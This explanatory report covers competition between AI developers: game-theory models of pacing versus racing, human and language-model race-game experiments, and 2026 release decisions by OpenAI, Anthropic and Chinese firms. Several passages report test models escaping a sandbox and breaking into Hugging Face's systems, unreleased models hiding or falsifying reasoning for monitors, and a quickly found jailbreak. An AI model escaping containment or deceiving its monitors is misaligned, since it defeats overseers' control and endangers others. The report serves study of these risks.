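- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing isn't.

The lower cutoff is the growth in profits that each firm gives up when both slow down. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. When the hazard is between the two, firms are willing to slow down together, but neither will do so alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that slows down briefly while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing. If both slowed down from the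 start, each would get 0.4.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because the leader then gives up less by pacing. If g rose to 0.8, they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would be enough to rule out endless racing. However, the pacing strategy doesn't lead to restraint if capabilities start far ahead of safety. Waiting for safety to catch up would then sacrifice too much, so the leader keeps racing. The equilibrium therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks today's models are already well past what their developers can control.

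When pacing and racing are both possible, the threat of a race can make firms keep an agreement to pace. Each firm paces as long as the other always has, and races forever after any breach. But a firm can hide its progress by keeping its best model internal. If rivals see a model only after a delay L, a firm that cheats can race unnoticed for that long and gain a lead of L(1 − g), which it then keeps.

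In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the delay in detecting cheating is short enough. With the numbers above, the formula gives a limit of about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Firms that fear disaster less must be able to catch a cheat sooner. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the delay is. The paper suggests letting outside evaluators track internal models, as METR did at Anthropic. The calculation explains why hidden models make restraint fragile, though it doesn't address how rivals could check on one another.

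### How people play the race game

All these results assume rational players. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one other. Each round, both companies chose simultaneously between Safe development, which advanced them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

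Unsafe play also paid more in each round.

| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

At the end, a player who had won or tied for first place could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept their points from the rounds and ran no risk of a setback.

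Players had a very strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize. Even with the maximum setback risk set at 90%, that single choice would carry only a 10% risk, and the player's expected score would rise to about 99. If both always chose Unsafe, each would expect about 7 points at a maximum risk of 90%, 27 at 60% and 61 at 10%. At the 10% maximum, both players would do slightly better by always choosing Unsafe than by always choosing Safe, so the game was hardly a dilemma at that level.

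The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both were wrong. People didn't play Safe more often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and their willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. They did choose Unsafe somewhat more often at 10%, a level the researchers added later.

The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that people cut corners because others do. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. In the kind of analysis they had registered, which allows for differences between pairs, the estimate was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

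The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were behind were estimated to choose it less often. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to each other's choices than that they panic when they fall behind.

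The experiment also left out the feature that matters most in the theory, that a loss of control could hurt everyone. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limitation. Their results provide little evidence about what people would do if a rival's recklessness could ruin them too.

### How AI models play it

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 human records of the same game with 420 from seven language models, 60 for each model. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

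| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Five of the seven models were small, cheap versions, although the paper's subtitle refers to frontier models.

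People also varied much more than any one model. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, they found eleven common patterns, and the human players showed all of them. Every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of these patterns, and in each one both players began with Safe choices. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost exactly, but about half its records fitted none of the patterns. A government that used one model to simulate a rival's decisions could therefore get a misleadingly narrow range of answers, even if the average looked right.

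In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe about 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When one sentence in the prompt described its executive as very willing to take risks, the rates rose to 63% when leading and 50% when last, reversing the order, so that sentence affected its choices more than the model's position in the race did.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and its choices sometimes changed when neutral letters replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe". The larger models may do much better, but a low rate of Unsafe choices could still be due as much to the word itself as to how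 the models assess racing.

### What the models leave out

Different people within a state can have different values of C. Roussel and colleagues point out that leaders also compete in domestic politics, where the next election may matter more to them than the country's long-term interest. Companies are similar. A founder may gain fame and a fortune by finishing first and lose both by finishing second, whereas most of the public would benefit similarly from either company's product. Winning is worth less to the public and catastrophe is just as bad, so the public's C is higher than the founder's. The people who decide whether to race may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while the people they represent are in a trust game.

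Rivals can also differ in how much they fear catastrophe. Suppose that in the two-state example, with a 15% risk however many race, one state has a C of 1 and the other a C of 5. The less worried state races whatever the other does. The more worried state knows this and races too, because its expected payoff is −0.325 if it races and −0.75 if it doesn't. One state that thinks the risk is tiny, or doesn't mind catastrophe, is therefore enough to start a race.

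The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is overconfident. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which people who all mean to act responsibly disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide for everyone. If each of seven developers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 52%. Trust also gets harder, because a developer that had to be 81% sure that all six rivals would pause would need to be about 97% sure of each. This calculation assumes the developers act independently, though, and a single law could stop several of them at once.

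Most of the models also end when somebody wins, although the loser might still go on to build its own superintelligence, perhaps less carefully.

The two-state example overstates the benefit of pausing. It assumes that superintelligence will be safe if both states wait, which is true only if they use the time to learn how to control it. If a pause cut the risk from 15% to just 10%, waiting would be worth 0.45 − 0.10C to each state, and racing alone would remain tempting until C reached 8 rather than 2.33. If the pause didn't reduce the risk at all, pausing together would be worth as much as racing together, and neither state would have a reason to wait.

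## How competition affects the release of new models

Companies choose between racing and pausing with every new model, when they decide how long to test it, what safeguards to add and who may use it. A rival's launch can change each of these decisions. It usually makes a company hurry, but it sometimes gives the company a reason to keep its best model to itself.

### From training to release

After training a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, then adds safeguards. The developer can then release the model to everyone, restrict it to selected users, delay its release or keep it for internal use. These steps overlap, because developers also test half-trained models and often train a model further after the first tests.

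Delaying a new model by a week could cost OpenAI nearly $100 million in sales, assuming the model would raise its revenue of nearly $1 billion a week by 10%. The company would fall only slightly behind in capability, since the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about a quarter of a point a week. But a week can matter a lot when two companies are almost level and customers can easily switch to the better model.

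A delay during training sets a company back the most, because it holds up the research that depends on the new model, and therefore later models too. The delay can give the company time to set up a safer place to train. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model can therefore do damage long before its release. Companies know little about one another's progress during training, so a rumour about a rival may be enough to make a company hurry.

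A developer that spends another week testing a model loses mainly sales, because its researchers can start on the next model in the meantime. The extra week makes testers more likely to find abilities they would otherwise miss. The Financial Times, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), cited a tester of GPT-4 who said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the tests. If a rival launches a model during testing, the developer loses more sales with each further week, because customers who leave may not come back.

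Time spent on safeguards can make a model much harder to misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards also keep costing money after release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Effective compute at the frontier grows about tenfold a year, so a company gains 20% in about four weeks. Safeguards also block some legitimate work, so a rival with looser ones can attract the customers who complain.

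A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a bad release by withdrawing the model within hours, but one that publishes the weights can never take them back. An extra week before release is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model.

When a rival releases a new model, a company loses more by delaying its own. Delay also protects the public less if anyone can already get the same dangerous ability from the rival's model. This is a reasonable argument for releasing sooner, but a company can easily convince itself that it applies, because outsiders can rarely check whether the two models are equally dangerous.

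### When companies hurried

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-known example of a rushed release. Google had shown a similar system, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not released it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and The New York Times reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on March 21, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. Employees who tried Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar", according to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

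OpenAI later came under pressure itself. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its launch date of May 13, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is plausible, but automated tests mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of.

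Other companies released models before publishing information about their safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published its model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. People were therefore using both models before outsiders could judge the safety tests, though the late publication doesn't prove that the tests were late or careless.

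### Whether rivals take what a cautious company gives up

Companies rush like this because they fear that a rival will profit from any restraint. A rival did profit in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, described earlier. Within hours of the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). But that dispute was over how a customer could use existing models. There is much less evidence that rivals gained when companies restricted, delayed or weakened new models because of the models' hacking skills.

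On April 7, 2026, Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had equally good tools. It had no plans to make this version generally available and intended to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

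The defenders' head start was short. On April 30, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest hacking tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that day that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. AISI's researchers also took only six hours to find a way around its safeguards (a jailbreak) that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried.

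OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response, because 23 days is too short to develop a frontier model. It might have hurried the last steps, but there is no public evidence that it did. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* suggests that Anthropic's extra caution was unnecessary, or that it restricted Mythos because it lacked the compute to serve more people. If compute was the reason, Anthropic may also have been concerned about safety, but it would have given up less by restricting the model, since it couldn't have served those customers anyway.

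The first explanation looks weaker after AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI had matched the earlier version within weeks, but the restriction still kept a more dangerous tool from attackers.

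### OpenAI's delay of Astra

OpenAI made a more expensive decision in August. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic did over the next four weeks.

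| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Warns about Astra and pauses internal work on it that doesn't meet new security rules | |
| August 14 | | Reports that it doesn't need to pause if it follows its safeguards |
| August 18 | Discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | |
| August 28 | Restarts the large run | |
| September 1 | Rates Astra critical, but considers its safeguards good enough for release | |
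| By September 2 | | Updates its Fable and Mythos models, with fewer safety interruptions |
| September 3 | Begins releasing Astra, first to selected organisations | |

OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers better, extend its monitoring and test whether the model would misbehave. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests after learning how the last escape happened, and the next one could happen differently.

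The delay was also limited. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, and only 27 days passed between its first warning and the start of the release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, wants the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI to answer for its decisions in the Hugging Face affair, including how soon it resumed training and evaluating the same models. The models' attack had involved more than 17,000 actions over one weekend. OpenAI writes that the new security work incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure.

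Anthropic didn't slow down when OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic's updated models interrupted medical and biology questions 85% less often, and cybersecurity interruptions per session fell by roughly 60% for some users. Customers had complained about needless refusals, so Anthropic had reason to make the change regardless of OpenAI. Better filters can also interrupt people less without letting more harmful requests through. Nobody has shown that Anthropic loosened its safeguards to exploit OpenAI's delay, though the timing is suggestive.

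If it did try to, it apparently didn't gain much. When Astra came out, OpenAI said that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI therefore kept its place at the frontier despite a month's caution. A company that released every model four weeks late might do worse, because its delays would add up if each new model helped build the next.

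Competition for staff may have encouraged OpenAI's pause. Andrew Freedman, head of the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of the company's researchers would have left without the pause. OpenAI had recently lost several senior people who worked on safety or ethics, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Freedman expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to check that its models behave as intended.

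### Restraint in China

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable at hacking instead of delaying its release, which came on October 23. It removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous Kimi had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

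Moonshot's precaution doesn't seem to have helped any rival, since K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models in December. It was worth taking because Moonshot was going to publish the weights and, according to The Decoder, AISI warns that the hacking skills of open models create a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". But anyone with enough skill and compute can train an open-weight model further, and might restore some of what Moonshot removed.

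Another Chinese company, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Both companies showed a little restraint while they were trying to catch up, though they kept building stronger models. American companies that refuse to slow down often assume that Chinese developers would show no restraint.

### What the companies' policies allow

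Since 2023 the leading companies have published policies describing which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Several of them make exceptions for competition. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

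These conditions rule out simply copying a careless competitor. But if every company adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them, and the others would stay only somewhat above it. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so the clause may change.

The clause makes more sense for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one permissive model, so a second adds little risk. But a second model does add to the risk of losing control, because each model could escape or deceive its developers separately. If two unsafe models each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second would raise the total risk from 5% to nearly 10%. A rival's recklessness therefore does little to justify weakening safeguards against loss of control.

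Google likewise wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In version 3, which took effect in February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause even if other developers did not, and separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

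Time reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Roussel and colleagues similarly found that a clear leader can pause first. But Anthropic's policy gives little protection when several companies are almost level, because each can reasonably say that it isn't clearly ahead. The policy also leaves the decision to Anthropic's leaders, who would lose most by pausing.

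### A race to the top, or a reason to leave

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company publishes its safety methods and attracts staff with its good practices, so others have to match it. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

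He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he has called for slower progress.

The events of 2026 support part of his argument. Semafor noted that OpenAI's phased release of Astra echoed Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that after Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, Altman said OpenAI would do so too. OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic, which introduced a method of monitoring business customers without storing their data that was very similar to one OpenAI had previewed.

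Companies seem to copy one another most readily when a practice requires fairly little sacrifice or pleases customers. The training pause that OpenAI disclosed on August 18 required far more. Anthropic, which had said four days earlier that it didn't need to pause, didn't follow OpenAI's example. The race to the top is therefore a plausible way to spread better tests and monitoring, but there is little evidence yet that it can make rivals give up months of progress.

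In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit. Amodei's strategy depends on such people staying, because they build the safeguards and because a company's reward for being careful is that it can hire them.

Whether safety researchers should stay at an AI company depends on how their work affects releases. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may persuade managers to delay a model, but one who fixes the flaw may let them release the model sooner and move on to a more powerful one. Concern inside a company isn't enough to stop development. An Anthropic researcher told Fortune (2026) that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

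Leaving also has drawbacks. If only the most worried people go, those who remain to decide on the next release will be less worried on average. One quiet departure probably achieves little, but a credible threat by many researchers to leave could achieve a lot if Freedman is right that the fear of losing more of them contributed to OpenAI's pause. Amodei's own argument supports this. If companies respond when a few recruits explain why they turned down a job, they should also respond when established researchers explain why they quit.

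### Models that companies keep for themselves

In internal deployment, a company uses a model in its own work before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Anthropic has used an unreleased system called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In August, Anthropic had no plans to offer the system to customers. A company that works this way can speed up its research without first making the model safe for the public.

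The practice may become more important. On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their monitors. Many employees no longer believed that their company could release such models safely, but they disagreed about whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training them.

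The sources were anonymous, and the article gives no test results outsiders could check. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Competition can give a company a reason to withhold a model, because releasing it lets rivals use it in their own research and distil it. Suppose a new model makes any company's research 20% faster. A company that keeps it secret for six months gains about five weeks on a rival that would otherwise have had it too. If the company cares more about reaching superintelligence first than about this year's sales, it may compete better by keeping the model secret, although outsiders will see this as caution.

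Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could afford to withhold everything, because each needs revenue to pay for compute. But a company could sell an older model and keep its best one for research. Mills describes a compromise in which companies would keep a frontier model in-house and sell products for science, mathematics and business that use it.

Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but it doesn't prevent loss of control. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. OpenAI now treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The more important internal use becomes, the less outsiders can learn from release dates about who is ahead or who has slowed down.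 In Fudenberg and Koh's model, delays in detecting a rival's progress make cooperation break down.

### When the government decides

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

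*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that an American company had warned officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all frontier companies from deploying new models.

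If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order did little to protect the public, because attackers could switch to a rival's model as easily as customers could. A rule for the whole industry would have avoided this problem, at least among American companies, since none would have gained from another's compliance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's own chief executive, Amodei, says he wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. He would require independent tests first, limit the power to four kinds of danger and add protections against political favouritism. In *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026), some investors and executives said they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

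The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. Within weeks, one of Anthropic's customers asked a court to overturn the order.

The government soon relaxed the restrictions. On June 26 it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. By July 1 Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

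The order didn't stop Anthropic from training new models, but it affected internal deployment. The company had to keep Mythos 5 from some of its staff for two weeks, until the June 26 exemption also covered its foreign employees.

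## Whether competition makes stopping impossible

People who say that superintelligence can't be stopped may mean any of four things:

- no single company can stop it;
- no single state can stop it;
- all the companies and states together can't stop it;
- no stop could last forever.

People often support one of these claims with evidence for another. For instance, a company can't stop its rivals by quitting, but that is weak evidence about what governments could do together.

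### What supports each claim

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so close in capability that none of them could end the race by leaving it. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic kept training. TSMC could do more than any developer to stop the race by refusing to sell chips, but neither Taiwan nor the United States would probably let it.

A state can do more than a company because its laws bind every developer in the country. The US government has authority over all three leading companies and about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, so it could halt work at the present frontier. It has no authority over Chinese developers, but it can slow them by restricting their access to chips. China has much less power over American companies. No state can stop superintelligence on its own, but the United States could probably delay it.

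The obstacles to a halt by all states together would be mainly political. Every likely builder is subject to the US or Chinese government and needs large data centres, so each government could enforce a halt at home if both wanted one. Each would also have to be able to check on the other. Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) lists competition, the US government's reluctance and geopolitics as the main barriers. All three depend on decisions that people could change, though doing so may be hard.

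Even a partial, temporary limit could slow progress substantially, though it might not last forever because chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and governments change. If governments froze the size of the largest training runs, better algorithms alone would take more than eleven years to produce the gain that compute and algorithms together now produce in five. This assumes the growth rates used earlier, fourfold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithms. The delay would be shorter if AI sped up research on algorithms.

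### Amodei's argument

Vinge and OpenAI's founders argued briefly that someone would always continue. Amodei made a fuller case in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". The recipe is so simple, he argued, that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company doesn't build it, others will, nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He didn't see how anyone could convince those countries to stop, because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody can enforce a halt.

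He also thought the democracies would struggle to restrain themselves. Anthropic had campaigned for chip export controls and moderate regulation, but American policymakers had largely rejected even these, which he blamed on the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn. He wrote that AI is "such a glittering prize" that human civilisation finds it very hard to impose any restraints on it. In June Amodei described AI's military value by comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

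Two separate obstacles may stand in the way of stopping superintelligence development. Authoritarian states may continue regardless, in which case democracies that stopped would give up their lead. American legislators may also be unwilling to act because of the money AI promises, but voters could remove that obstacle without China's consent.

The essay also contains a partial answer to the problem of enforcement. Amodei wanted to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking machines, and to use the time gained to build AI more carefully. He thought this could work for a few years at most, until the autocracies made their own chips. But if the democracies can slow China down for years, they could offer to relax the controls in return for a halt they could verify.

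Amodei has since changed his position. In September he called for a global slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind agreed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). On December 6 he went further and supported a global pause that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (The Express Tribune, 2026). He still opposed a pause by the United States alone. He wanted any pause to be verifiable, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), and doubted that an agreed pause would last, according to *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

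He thought it more realistic that the democracies would constrain China through export and security controls, and that China would limit its own AI because AI threatens the Communist Party. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in January that authoritarian countries would simply keep going. A government that fears losing power has a reason to slow down even without foreign persuasion, but Beijing has so far rejected American calls to do so.

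### Three replies

One reply is that believing the race is inevitable helps to make it so. In the trust game described earlier, each state pauses only if it is confident enough that the other will. If every adviser tells the US president that China will never stop, the president will race, and Chinese advisers can then say the same about America. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who argued that even if technology doesn't determine the course of history, it matters that powerful people think it does. According to Tech Policy Press, the journalist Karen Hao has documented how talk of inevitability closes off debate and protects a few companies from accountability.

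A state can race against a rival that isn't racing. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German bomb, but in 1942 Germany decided not to attempt one on an industrial scale. Allied investigators learned this in late 1944, but the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, and almost none of his colleagues did the same.

Expectations can also shift toward slowing down. In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace" (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). But confidence that a rival will slow down helps only if both sides would prefer to stop. If one would race regardless, the other would lose by trusting it.

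Another reply is that a technology that endangers its owner is not worth racing for. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) argues that the winner of the race may be the AI itself. Grace also distinguishes an arms race from a "suicide race", in which anyone who builds the weapon destroys everyone, including themselves, so a rival's plans are no reason to build it. She points out that the whole world avoids eating sand without any treaty, because people know it would be bad for them. If leaders were equally sure that superintelligence would kill them, good information might be enough to stop them from building it.

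This argument is convincing for a machine that everyone expects to be fatal. Few people are that pessimistic, as Grace acknowledges, and earlier models are profitable. A company can benefit from each new model until one escapes its control, and it may not know beforehand which one will. The danger to the owner therefore discourages only the last part of the race, and competitors disagree about where that part begins.

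Grace also argues that even a temporary delay is valuable. She suspects that people treat a temporary halt as if it were no halt at all. Each extra year gives the world about eight billion person-years, and using even a tiny fraction of them well would improve safety. Relations between countries may improve in the meantime, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when covid spread. Amodei thinks a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

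A pause in training larger models would help less if companies kept buying chips. At the present rate of growth, they would have about five times as much compute after two years. The first model trained after the pause could be a sudden jump, with less time to study the steps in between. A pause that also limited new chips would avoid this, but it would cost the industry much more and postpone the medical benefits that Bostrom gives as a reason for going ahead.

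### Valuable technologies that people held back

Grace thinks people choose their technologies much more freely than talk of inevitability suggests. In her example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes many other technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, but says many still need much more analysis.

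Some of these cases are doubtful examples of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to drivers who considered petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries' short range is at least as good an explanation. In other cases, governments ran out of money or officials lost an internal fight. Maas accepts that it can be hard to tell these motives apart.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has studied three cases more closely. The table gives the group's rough estimates from *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

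| Technology | Value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners oppose even the experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Bans, local opposition and costly safety rules |
| Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives | Medical ethics and review boards |

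These sums are large even for the AI industry, whose capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of the restraint to social norms backed by regulation. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers might have lost its standing and gone out of business. Regulators also tend to be cautious, because they are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful.

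Scientists have the most influence while a field is young. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A norm that depends on a small profession can therefore collapse quickly if one respected member abandons it.

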